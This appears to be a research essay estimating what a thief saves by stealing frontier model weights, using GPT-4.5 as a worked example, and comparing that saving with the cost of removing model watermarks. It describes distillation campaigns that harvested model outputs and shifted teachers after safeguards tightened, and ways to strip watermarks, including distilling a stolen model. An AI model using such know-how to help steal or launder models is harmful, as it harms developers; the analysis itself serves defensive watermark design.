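Realistic figures are hard to find. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. If that rise had come four months sooner, the company would have sold about $13 billion more. A thief would earn far less, because Anthropic already had products, customers and a reputation, and better models were only part of the reason its revenue grew. The thief would also need scarce chips to serve customers, and selling the model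 openly would give the owner a chance to find the watermark.

The third way is to ask what a state would pay to have a capability sooner. Of the three, only this one measures what an intelligence service or an army wants. A few months' lead in hacking could let either break into systems before their owners fix the flaws. AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and that these jumps prompted international warnings.

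No market sets a price for such a lead, and a government has no reason to reveal what it would pay. Estimates of national AI projects don't help much either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) cites a calculation that an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could pay for a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. That suggests how much a state could spend on AI, but not what it would pay to have one model four months earlier.

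### Counting the same work twice

Valuing each month saved at the developer's monthly R&D spending causes serious double counting if the estimate already includes experiments. That spending pays for experiments, training runs, data and staff, and the formula for the saving already has a term for each.

OpenAI's experiments in 2024 cost about $4.5 billion, and the central estimate was that a capable follower avoided $1.8 billion of that. Suppose an estimator then adds $2.6 billion for four months saved, valued at OpenAI's monthly spending. About $1.5 billion of that addition is again for experiments, and the remaining $1.1 billion is for final runs, data and staff. None of it is a new saving, because the follower would have used those four months to do work whose cost is already counted in the other terms.

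The monthly rate can still serve as a check. Four months of OpenAI's experiments cost $1.5 billion, reasonably close to the $1.8 billion estimated from the repeat share. The agreement is partly luck, since both figures depend on rough assumptions, but a tenfold difference would have been a reason to recheck the number of months or the repeat share.

Extra profit doesn't overlap with the cost of development if the estimator counts only sales minus the cost of serving customers during the months gained. A state's willingness to pay is harder to separate from that cost. If an official says a stolen model would be worth $5 billion, the figure may already include the cost of building one. If it does, the estimator has to subtract the other terms in the estimate and enter only the remainder as the value of time.

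It is safest to report time separately, in months, and to add a dollar value only if the thief's use of the model is known. For a follower that sells access, the entry might read "four to eight months, worth $200 million to $400 million in extra profit", using the invented figures above. For an intelligence service, it should read "four to eight months, not priced". Without a price, the dollar total is too low for a thief in a hurry, but the reader can see what is missing.

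### Why later months are worth less

Multiplying one monthly value by the number of months usually gives too much, because newer models soon overtake the stolen one. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No later model has come close:

| Model | Reached the top | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
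| o1-mini | September 2024 | 96 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |

The index counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Epoch AI says that counting only significant differences would make several leads moderately longer, but GPT-4's lead would still stand out.

A follower that steals the best model on release day may therefore have the best model for only about seven weeks. For the rest of the four months, it has a good model that competes with better ones. Token prices also fall. Nvidia's finance chief said in November 2026 that they had dropped nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Chip rental rates rose over the same period, so anyone running a stolen model on rented chips and selling access would have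 earned less per token while paying more to produce it.

If the first month is worth $100 million and each later month is worth 30% less than the one before, four months are worth about $253 million, not $400 million. The 30% is invented, and the right rate depends on how the thief uses the model. A thief who only needs it for a fixed job, such as translating documents, loses little when a better model appears. A laboratory that uses the stolen model to speed up its own research might keep some of its lead after the model is out of date. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that these gains were noticeable at most but would probably grow within a few years.

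The time saved also depends on the date of the theft. If a follower would have matched a model four months after its release, stealing it on release day saves four months, but stealing it three months later saves only one. GPT-4.5 ranked below o1 on the index even when it came out in February 2025. A rival with a model as good as o1 would probably have saved no time by stealing GPT-4.5, unless it wanted something that GPT-4.5 did better.

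## Subtracting what the thief still pays and could have had anyway

The estimate does not yet include the costs the thief still bears or the cap set by cheaper alternatives. The cost of the theft usually reduces a large saving only slightly, but a good alternative can reduce it to almost nothing.

### Costs that the theft adds

A cost reduces the saving only if the thief would have avoided it by developing its own model. The cost of the theft is one such cost. RAND sorts attackers into five levels and gives each a maximum budget for one operation: $1,000 for an amateur, $10,000 for a lone professional, $1 million for a criminal syndicate, $10 million for a standard operation by a leading state agency, and $1 billion for one of such an agency's top priorities. These are ceilings meant to help developers plan their defences, so they give only the order of magnitude of what a theft might cost.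 They also exclude the infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, which is appropriate here because the state had already paid for them.

In the running example of OpenAI in 2024, a capable follower avoids about $1.8 billion in experiments alone. A $10 million operation would barely reduce that saving, while a $1 billion operation would cancel more than half of it. An estimate made before the theft also has to allow for failed attempts. If each attempt costs $10 million and one in four succeeds, the thief should expect to spend $40 million to get the weights.

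RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later adapted the 2024 framework to the know-how behind models, again with five levels of attacker. RAND's 2024 budgets may now be too high, because AI has made some hacking cheaper. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals who attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. But a frontier developer is presumably a harder target than the airlines and drone makers in those cases, and it can use AI to defend itself.

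Keeping a theft secret can cost a company more than carrying it out. In an invented example, a follower could make a profit of $20 million a month by selling access to its own model but only $12 million with a stolen one, because it has to avoid customers who ask where the model came from. Secrecy then costs it $96 million a year. If the estimator has already used the lower profit to value the months gained, only the loss in later months is left to subtract.

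The cost of legal risk is the likely payment multiplied by its probability. Hytera's liability for Motorola's trade secrets came to $407 million including punitive damages, so a follower that expected a 10% chance of a similar judgment would subtract about $41 million. It might also lose access to chips. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked US lawmakers to restrict access to advanced American computing for companies that use a model's answers to copy it. Lawmakers are unlikely to be more lenient with a company that stole the weights. An intelligence service has no customers to lose and little to fear from a US court, so it can leave out most of these costs.

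The thief also gets no updates, while a customer renting access can switch to each new version as it comes out. The lack of updates matters less when theft is compared with building a model, because the builder would have to pay for the next one too. The builder would still have its data and team, but the net figures for data and staff already allow for this.

### Costs that any owner would bear

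The hardware that runs a frontier model is expensive, though most of its cost cancels out. As an example, assume a model with 2 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The weights fill 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone take up 25 chips. The chips also need memory for the texts they are working on, so assume 40 chips, or five servers of eight. At $2.35 per chip-hour, the contract price in March 2026, one copy of the model costs:

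> 40 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.35 = about $0.82 million a year

If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, generating a token takes about 2e11 FLOP. At 10% of their peak speed, the 40 chips would produce about 20,000 tokens a second. That is roughly 620 billion tokens a year at $1.30 per million, which is consistent with RAND's estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. An intelligence unit might manage with one copy, but a company with many customers might need a hundred, which would take 4,000 chips and cost $82 million a year.

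The cost of running the stolen model doesn't reduce the saving if the thief's own model would have needed the same chips. If an equally good model could have run on half as many, the larger stolen one costs an extra $0.41 million a year to run for one copy, or $41 million for a hundred. The difference could matter for GPT-4.5, since reasoning techniques soon let developers match very large models with smaller ones.

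If the thief would otherwise have rented access, the full cost of the chips needed to run the stolen model is subtracted from the savings, because the price of access already includes the developer's chips. At $15 per million tokens, someone who needs 10 billion tokens a year would pay $150,000 for access. Running a stolen copy all year would cost more than five times as much, even if the theft itself cost nothing. The stolen copy becomes cheaper only above about 55 billion tokens a year.

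Running a large model also requires software that spreads it over many chips and shares them among users. A capable follower already has such software for its own models, so adapting it to an unfamiliar model is an added cost. If 10 to 30 engineers need three to six months, at $80,000 each per month, the work costs $2.4 million to $14.4 million. A group with no AI laboratory would have had to set up serving software for its own model too, so the theft adds only the extra time needed to understand someone else's model. The same reasoning applies to tools and content filters. Free harnesses work well for programming, so replacing the programming tools should cost little.

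| Cost after the theft | What to subtract |
|---|---|
| The theft, including failed attempts | All of it |
| Chips to run the model | Only the extra chips, or all of them if the alternative was rented access |
| Serving software, tools and filters | Only the extra work caused by an unfamiliar model |
| Lost customers and legal risk | All of it, unless already deducted from profits |
| No updates | Nothing if the alternative was building, or the value of new versions if it was renting |

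The cost of removing a watermark does not belong in this table, because the finished saving is the amount we will compare it with.

### What the thief could have had anyway

The cap in the formula is the price of an equally useful alternative. The next-best model is often slightly worse, so we have to add the value of the difference:

> Maximum saving = price of the next-best model + value of what it does worse − costs that the theft adds

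Because an open-weight model is free to download, a thief saves only the difference in value between the stolen model and the open one. Suppose a company would earn $10 million a year with the stolen model and $9 million with an open one (again invented figures). It can save at most $1 million a year by stealing, even if building the stolen model would have cost it billions. If the theft cost $1 million, that would cancel out the first year's saving.

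A stolen model may be only slightly better than one the thief could have downloaded. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, cites scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index of 163 for the closed Claude Fable 5 and 158 for the open-weight Kimi K3. Those five points could be worth nothing to someone who translates documents and a great deal to someone whose task only the better model can do. The gap also changes with time. SCSP estimates that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about three points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, and by about nine that November. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 a month after R1, so many people who might have stolen GPT-4.5 could have downloaded R1 and found it nearly as useful.

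Distillation is the other main alternative. The largest campaign disclosed in 2026, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, according to a news story on the site of the local station WDEZ. Anthropic had earlier reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together. Both come from Anthropic, and SCSP describes the company's earlier counts as allegations that have not been independently verified.

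Answers on this scale are cheap compared with a frontier training run. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the number of those exchanges at over 13 million, which gives about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that length, the 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.2 trillion tokens and cost $17 million at $15 per million tokens. The distillers may have paid less, because they shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

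The same advisory calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" obtained through distillation. If that cost is what DeepSeek paid for the answers, the missing amount is probably modest. If it is what American companies spent to build models that could give those answers, the amount is huge, but a distiller doesn't pay it, so it doesn't raise the cap.

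A distiller spends most of its money training its own model. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company approach a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on what distillation saves. If "several" means three to six, a $400 million training run would cost about $70 million to $130 million with distillation.

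The reduction is much larger for a narrow skill. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 needed orders of magnitude less pre-training compute to reach a given score on a mathematics test, but only several times less on a test of graduate-level science. Someone who wants one skill may therefore need very little data. Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

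But distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing, according to NDTV's article, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Smaller distilled models lose more. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, while distilled models scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI adds that distillers probably still need to do large-scale reinforcement learning.

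Distillation also requires access to a teacher model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic as saying that early evidence suggested new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. Anonymous sources say DeepSeek and Moonshot AI then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but this is unverified. If they are right, one developer's defences do little to raise the cap while a competitor offers a similar model with looser controls. Distillers can also change teachers quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

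### Which thieves the cap limits

For a group with no AI laboratory, the cap almost always limits the saving, and even a modest theft budget can cancel the small amount that remains. The billions calculated from the other terms therefore apply only if the group could and would have built a model.

For a capable follower, the cap usually lowers the estimate but leaves a substantial saving. The follower can train on a leader's answers, but it still has to pay for experiments, its own final training run and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI takes the large experiment budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai as evidence that copying others' innovations had not removed the need for experiments. The follower also gets a somewhat weaker model, some months later.

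A follower might steal know-how instead of weights. RAND notes that some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. With enough of these, the follower could skip many experiments, and stealing the weights would then mainly save it the final run and months of time. Outsiders are unlikely to know how much the follower could have learned this way, so the upper end of its repeat share may be too high.

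A rival at the frontier already has a model it can use, so stealing another saves it at most the value of whatever the stolen model does better, minus the added costs of theft.

The cap may not apply if the stolen model can do something that no open or rentable model can. Epoch AI notes that frontier companies could keep their most powerful models private or release them only to selected customers, which would make distillation much harder. But a limited release may not be enough. The three US agencies claim that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the open-weight model only five points behind it. SCSP warns that scores alone can't show how much of a Chinese model's progress came from distillation.

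Outsiders can't copy the answers of an unreleased model. A thief who needs its special ability has to build an equivalent or go without, so stealing it saves the full cost of building one, or what the ability is worth to that thief if that is less. The clearest example is a rich government that wants a new hacking capability. Such a government is also the thief most likely to make the theft a top priority, so the cost of the operation could reduce the saving by as much as $1 billion.

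## Putting the lines together in a worked estimate

GPT-4.5 is the best closed model for a complete example because OpenAI developed it mostly in 2024, the only year for which outsiders have both an audited total for the company's R&D spending and an estimate of what its final training runs cost.

### Three inputs from two sources

| Input | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | $0.4 billion | Epoch AI's estimate from the training cluster |
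| Other R&D compute | $4.5 billion | Epoch AI's $5 billion for the year, minus all final runs |
| R&D expense beyond compute | $2.8 billion | The audited $7.81 billion in Zitron's report, minus the same $5 billion |

The inputs add up to $7.7 billion. That is slightly less than the audited total because they leave out the final runs of OpenAI's other models, which cost about $80 million.

The last input is the least reliable, because it is the difference between a figure in the accounts and an estimate based on press reports. Where the two sources overlap, they are consistent. Both put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion, and the cost of revenue in the accounts, $2.65 billion, is enough to cover the $1.8 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on serving customers. But they may treat research computing differently. Epoch AI counted $2 billion of it for 2024, twice the amount in the documents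 that OpenAI showed investors. If the audited accounts also counted only $1 billion, then computing made up $4 billion of the $7.81 billion and other expenses came to $3.8 billion.

If the same repeat share applies to computing and other expenses, the saving depends only on their sum, so a mistake in how the audited total is split between them doesn't change the saving. For example, moving $1 billion from "other R&D compute" to "R&D expense beyond compute" leaves the sum at $7.3 billion.

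The calendar year doesn't quite match the model's development either. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run began in May 2024 and ended in September. Most of what OpenAI learned in the last three months of 2024 therefore came too late to affect the weights, but some of its 2023 work contributed to them. If OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year, the twelve months to September cost about a quarter less than the calendar year. So $7.3 billion is probably too high for this model, even before removing research that served only other models.

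### The saving at three repeat shares

With these inputs, the first terms of the formula become:

> Saving before deductions = $0.4 billion + repeat share × ($4.5 billion + $2.8 billion)

The table shows the result for repeat shares of 10%, 30% and 60%. These shares are illustrative, because nobody has measured one.

| Repeat share | Final run | Other compute avoided | Other expense avoided | Total | Multiple of the final run |
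|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.40 billion | $0.45 billion | $0.28 billion | $1.1 billion | 2.8 |
| 30% | $0.40 billion | $1.35 billion | $0.84 billion | $2.6 billion | 6.5 |
| 60% | $0.40 billion | $2.70 billion | $1.68 billion | $4.8 billion | 12 |

The final run is the larger part of the saving only if the repeat share is below about 5.5%.

All three totals assume that everything OpenAI's researchers did in 2024 helped produce GPT-4.5, which can't be right because the company was also developing a video model. If only half of the $7.3 billion contributed to GPT-4.5, the totals fall to $0.8 billion, $1.5 billion and $2.6 billion. A 60% repeat share applied to half the spending gives the same $2.6 billion as a 30% share applied to all of it.

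The separate estimates for experiments, data and staff provide a check. For a capable follower, their central values were $1.8 billion, $0.12 billion and $0.4 billion. With the final run, they add up to $2.7 billion, within a range of $1.5 billion to $4.0 billion. This is close to the $2.6 billion in the table, but partly by luck, because the separate estimates use a higher central repeat share for experiments and staff (40%) but a lower total for OpenAI's data and staff. They put that total at $1.3 billion, less than half of the $2.8 billion derived from the accounts. The $1.5 billion difference could be higher pay than assumed, software and equipment, or computing that the press reports missed.

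### Which thief each case fits

A repeat share of 10% fits a rival at the frontier, which has already done nearly all of the same research. The $1.1 billion applies only if the rival would still have needed a new training run. If it already had an equally good model, the amount falls to $0.7 billion at most.

The 30% case fits a capable follower with a working laboratory and results of its own. It is in the lower half of the 20% to 60% range suggested earlier for such a thief. At the central value of 40%, the follower would save $3.3 billion.

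The 60% case fits a weaker follower that has money and chips but few useful results, and that steals a model built with unpublished methods. A group with no AI laboratory would have a repeat share of about 100% and would avoid spending $7.7 billion, almost as much as OpenAI's entire R&D expense for the year. That figure applies only if the group would otherwise have built such a model.

The next step is to subtract the cost of the theft. Suppose the thief needs four attempts at $10 million each, spends $8 million on engineers to get the model running, and expects to lose $41 million on average to lawsuits. These costs total about $0.1 billion. The table also shows what remains after a $1 billion operation, RAND's upper limit for a top priority of a leading state agency.

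| Thief | Before deductions | After $0.1 billion in theft costs | After a $1 billion operation | Time saved, not priced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival at the frontier (10%) | $1.1 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion | 0 to 3 months |
| Capable follower (30%) | $2.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.6 billion | 4 to 8 months |
| Weaker follower (60%) | $4.8 billion | $4.7 billion | $3.8 billion | 8 months or more |

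The months assume a theft on release day, and they stay outside the dollar totals to avoid counting the same work twice.

### How the cap changes the answer

The cap depends on what else was available on the day of the theft. GPT-4.5 shows how quickly that can change.

The first case is a theft in October 2024, just after the training run probably ended. DeepSeek had not yet released R1, so the follower's best alternative was probably to distil a model it could rent, such as GPT-4o. Distillation might have cut the cost of its own training run from $0.4 billion to about $0.1 billion. This alternative would have cost $2.3 billion in total if the follower still needed the same experiments, data and staff, or $1.6 billion if distillation also spared it half of the experiments. After theft costs, the follower therefore saves $1.5 billion to $2.2 billion, plus the value of any performance the distilled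 model lacks. The total saving is at most $2.5 billion, because the follower could also have built the better model without distillation.

Now suppose the same follower steals the same weights in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. By then it can download R1 for free. If GPT-4.5 would earn it $100 million (an invented figure) more than R1 before a better model came along, the theft saves it at most $100 million. Subtracting about $90 million in theft costs leaves at most about $10 million. A rival with a model as good as o1 would also have saved close to nothing, whatever its repeat share.

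The October figure is the better guide for choosing a watermark, because a thief decides whether to steal based on what it expects. In October, few people outside DeepSeek could have known that a free model of this quality was three months away.

### Which input moves the answer most

The table below starts from the capable follower's $2.6 billion, before deductions, and changes one input at a time. The estimate of OpenAI's total R&D compute stays at $5 billion, so raising the cost of the final run lowers the cost of experiments, and vice versa.

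| Input changed | Low and high value | Resulting saving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat share | 10% and 60% | $1.1 billion to $4.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Chip price for all computing | $1.50 and $3 an hour | $2.1 billion to $3.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Part of R&D that served GPT-4.5 | 50% and 100% | $1.5 billion to $2.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the final run | $0.13 billion and $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
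| R&D expense beyond compute | $0.7 billion and $2.8 billion | $2.0 billion to $2.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Total R&D compute | $4 billion and $6 billion | $2.3 billion to $2.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Chip price for the final run only | $1.50 and $3 an hour | $2.5 billion to $2.7 billion | $0.2 billion |

The repeat share matters about three times as much as any other input. The price of chips, which takes up most of the public argument about training costs, hardly matters if it affects only the final run. It matters more if the thief would have paid a different price than OpenAI did for all computing, including experiments. Even then, raising the price from about $2.10 to about $4.80 an hour would increase the saving only as much as doubling the repeat share from 30% to 60%.

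This ranking depends partly on the ranges chosen. The range for the repeat share spans a factor of six and the range for the chip price only a factor of two, so the repeat share was bound to look more important. When each input is raised by a tenth instead, the two are almost equally important. Raising the repeat share from 30% to 33% increases the saving by 8.5%, and raising the chip price for all computing by a tenth increases it by 6.8%.

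Chip prices and the repeat share differ mainly in how much anyone knows about them. Estimators can look up chip prices in surveys and contracts. For the repeat share, the closest thing to data is Denain and Wu's comparison of only three companies. A narrower range of 20% to 40% for the repeat share would be hard to defend on present evidence, and it would still move the saving by $1.5 billion, more than the whole range of chip prices does.

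A company that has followed a leader and kept records of its experiments could provide better evidence on the repeat share by marking which experiments it ran only because the leader had not published the answer. An insurer or a government could ask several such companies to do this in confidence. Even a rough count would probably improve the estimate more than another study of chip prices.

### What changes for a model of 2026

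R&D budgets have grown several-fold since 2024, but no one has published the share that any leading developer spent on final training runs in 2025 or 2026. Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would supply the data. Anthropic has since filed a prospectus that gives the cost of serving paying customers, but the figures Tom's Hardware took from it don't separate final runs from other research.

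An estimator can still scale up the 2024 result by the growth in R&D. Three comparisons with OpenAI in 2024 give different factors:

- OpenAI's R&D expense in 2025 was $19.18 billion, according to the accounts that Zitron obtained, or 2.5 times the 2024 figure.
- Barber and Denain report that OpenAI projected $19 billion of R&D compute for 2026, or 3.8 times the $5 billion for 2024.
- Anthropic's R&D compute for the year to June 2026 was roughly $9 billion, or 1.8 times OpenAI's in 2024.

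Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Business Standard. Of that, $2.33 billion fell in the first half, leaving $5.0 billion for the second. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 51% of the company's computing in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% in the first half of 2026. Applying those shares to the second half of 2025 gives $2.6 billion to $3.3 billion. Adding the $5.93 billion for the first half of 2026 gives a total of about $9 billion for the 12 months through June 2026.

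Multiplying the results for GPT-4.5 by the three factors gives the following amounts, before deductions:

| Growth since OpenAI in 2024 | Repeat share 10% | Repeat share 30% | Repeat share 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | $2.0 billion | $4.7 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 2.5 times | $2.8 billion | $6.5 billion | $12 billion |
| 3.8 times | $4.3 billion | $9.8 billion | $18 billion |

A capable follower with a repeat share of 30% would therefore save roughly $5 billion to $10 billion by stealing a leading model of 2026. This range holds only if spending on the final run and on all other R&D has grown in the same proportion since 2024, and if followers still have to repeat the same share of a leader's work. Nobody has confirmed either assumption, so the range is not a finding about any real model.

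The first assumption implies a final run of $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion, at the low end of the $1 billion to $4 billion suggested earlier for the largest run of 2026. In the middle row, the final run costs $1 billion and the follower avoids $6.5 billion. If the run cost $4 billion and total R&D stayed the same, there would be $3 billion less to spend on everything else, and the follower would avoid $8.6 billion, only about a third more.

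The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. Published methods such as DeepSeek's lower the repeat share, while new safeguards against distillation may raise it.

Part of the growth in spending also reflects higher chip prices and more products, rather than more work on each model. But 3.8 may not be the highest plausible factor. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to computing for 2026, more than seven times its whole computing bill for 2024. If serving customers takes less of that than OpenAI projected, R&D spending will have grown by more than 3.8 times.

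The cap may be much lower than any of these amounts, just as it was for GPT-4.5 once R1 was available.

### Checking someone else's estimate

Six questions are enough to find the most serious faults in a published estimate.

- **Whose cost is it?** The starting figure should be what a developer spent on building models, and company accounts contain many larger numbers that are not. OpenAI's costs and expenses for 2024 came to $12.48 billion, but that includes $1.11 billion for sales and marketing and $907 million for administration, as well as the cost of serving customers. Net losses are worse still. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times reports that $72.4 billion of this came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Spending commitments, such as the $895.4 billion that Financial Express reports for Anthropic, mostly pay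 for future computing and did nothing to produce a model that someone has already stolen.

- **Which thief does it describe?** If the estimate doesn't name one, the reader can work out the repeat share that it implies by subtracting the final run from the claimed saving and dividing the rest by the developer's other R&D spending. Suppose someone claims that stealing GPT-4.5 saved $6 billion. Subtracting $0.4 billion and dividing by $7.3 billion gives 77%. That might suit a thief starting almost from nothing, but it is too high for most followers and absurd for a rival at the frontier.

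- **Which year does it use?** At the growth rates that Epoch AI finds for OpenAI and Anthropic, a company's compute spending rises by 30% to 40% in a single quarter, so figures from different quarters can't simply be combined. The spending should come from the period in which the developer built the model, while the alternatives should be those available on the day of the theft.

- **What does it count twice?** A competent thief should rarely avoid more than the developer spent on R&D while building the model. For GPT-4.5, a total above about $7.8 billion, before any value for time, is therefore a warning. The estimator may have added the final run to a figure for R&D compute that already contains it, or added staff to an R&D expense that already includes pay. A total below that limit can still contain the same mistakes, so the reader should also check what each figure covers.

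- **What does it leave out?** An estimate based only on the final run would have missed 65% of the saving on GPT-4.5 in the 10% case and 92% in the 60% case. At the other extreme, an estimate may add up every cost of development and forget that the thief could have downloaded something nearly as good. A reader should look for theft costs, the cheapest alternative and the months saved, even if the estimator could put no price on some of them.

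- **Does it give a range or a single number?** No one can know the saving on GPT-4.5 to the nearest hundred million dollars while the repeat share remains a guess. If an estimate offers only one number, the reader can recalculate it with half and double the repeat share. For the capable follower, that turns $2.6 billion into $1.5 billion and $4.8 billion.

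## Comparing the saving with the cost of removing a watermark

In the middle case of the worked estimate, a capable follower who stole GPT-4.5 would have saved about $2.6 billion. A watermark makes that theft pointless only if removing it costs about that much. Most watermark research uses a lower standard, the cost of training the model again.

### The standard in watermark research

Researchers usually start by comparing the thief's two options, removing the watermark or training a model. *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough* (2020), which presents an attack on watermarks, requires a good attack to take much less computation than training from scratch, because otherwise the thief would have no reason to steal the model and would train their own. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) makes a similar assumption, and also takes into account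 getting data, finding out how the watermark works, and any usefulness the model loses.

For some thieves, data is scarcer than computation. *REFIT* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2021) argues that someone with enough data to train a good model has little reason to risk stealing one and removing its watermark, so it tests attackers who have much less data. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) makes the same objection to earlier attacks that needed as much data as the original training.

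Lukas and colleagues classify attacks by how long they take relative to training an unmarked model. An attack is fast if it takes less than 25% of the training time, medium if it takes 25% to 75%, and slow if it takes longer.

Formal definitions of an unremovable watermark have to make an exception for a thief who ignores the stolen model and trains a new one. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* does this by limiting the thief's time. If a procedure removes the mark in time t and leaves an accurate model, the definition requires that the same procedure also produce an accurate model in time t from any other model, even a useless one. Removing the mark therefore has to be as hard as training. The proof assumes that nobody can train an accurate model in much less than the usual time, so it covers only thieves who spend much less time than the original training run took.

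Christ and colleagues limit the thief's knowledge instead. In their definition, the thief receives a marked model and returns a changed one. The thief wins if the owner's test no longer detects the mark and the model's quality has fallen by no more than a set amount. A mark is unremovable if every efficient thief has a negligible chance of winning. "Efficient" here refers to how running time grows with the size of the problem, which does not translate directly into dollars.

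The proof shows that to remove the watermark, the thief has to change the last-layer biases by nearly √n times as much as the owner did when adding it, where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For 50,000 tokens, √n is about 224, though the proof establishes only how the factor grows with n and not its exact size. A change that large ruins the model's text. The result holds only if the thief is unsure what the original biases were.

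*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* also guarantees that a watermark survives unless the weights move more than a certain distance. It uses the number of training steps needed to move them that far as a rough measure of the thief's computing budget, but doesn't convert the steps into money. It does note that the $4.6 million estimate for training GPT-3 leaves out the cost of data and engineers.

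None of these standards includes the cost of the experiments behind a model. The omission hardly matters for the models in the tests, because the data were public and the designs well known, so there was little to pay for beyond the training run. Lukas and colleagues needed one hour on a single chip to train an unmarked model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and 100 hours on the much larger ImageNet, which would cost $200 at $2 per chip-hour. A frontier developer spends several times the cost of the final run on other work, so a standard that fits small image models is far too low for a frontier model.

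### Removal cost as a share of the saving

Removing a mark can cost a thief more than computing:

> Removal cost = computing + data + engineers' time + value of the usefulness lost + value of the delay

The next table compares several removal costs with the follower's $2.6 billion saving, before deductions. The final run is GPT-4.5's, at $0.4 billion.

| Removal cost | Amount | Share of the saving | What the thief keeps |
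|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the final run | $4 million | 0.15% | $2.6 billion |
| 25% of the final run | $100 million | 4% | $2.5 billion |
| 75% of the final run | $300 million | 12% | $2.3 billion |
| The whole final run | $400 million | 15% | $2.2 billion |
| The whole saving | $2.6 billion | 100% | Nothing |

If removing a watermark costs as much as retraining, and "retraining" means only the final run, the follower still keeps 85% of the saving. Removal would have to cost as much as six and a half final runs to take away the whole saving, so even an attack that Lukas and colleagues would call slow could be well worth paying for. The cost of retraining would be the right standard if it also included the experiments, data and staff that the follower would otherwise have had to pay for.

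The usual standard is weakest against the thieves who save the most, because the same removal cost is a smaller share of a larger saving. Paying for a whole final run would use up 35% of the saving for a rival at the frontier with a repeat share of 10%, but only 8% for a weaker follower with a repeat share of 60%.

Removing a watermark could use up more of the saving for a 2026 model if final runs now make up a larger share of R&D spending. In the scaled-up example, where a follower avoids $8.6 billion and the final run costs $4 billion, a removal cost equal to the run would use up 47% of the saving. No developer has published the figures needed to check this.

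A much weaker watermark is enough when the thief has a good alternative to stealing. By February 2025, the follower could download DeepSeek-R1 for free, so stealing GPT-4.5 would have saved the follower at most about $10 million after theft costs. A removal cost of $10 million, or 2.5% of the cost of the final training run, would have cancelled that saving. However, the October 2024 saving is still the better guide for choosing a watermark.

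### The most that removal can cost

For the follower, the upper limit on removal cost is the $2.6 billion it would otherwise have spent on building an unmarked model.

The real limit is lower for most watermarks, because the thief can distil the stolen model into a new one, which will have no watermark if the mark doesn't carry over. A thief with the weights also has advantages over a distiller who pays for access. The developer can't cut off access, and the thief can see the probability the stolen model gives to every possible token, as well as the text it produces. At the $1.30 per million tokens calculated earlier for running a large stolen model, generating a trillion tokens of training text would cost about $1.3 million.

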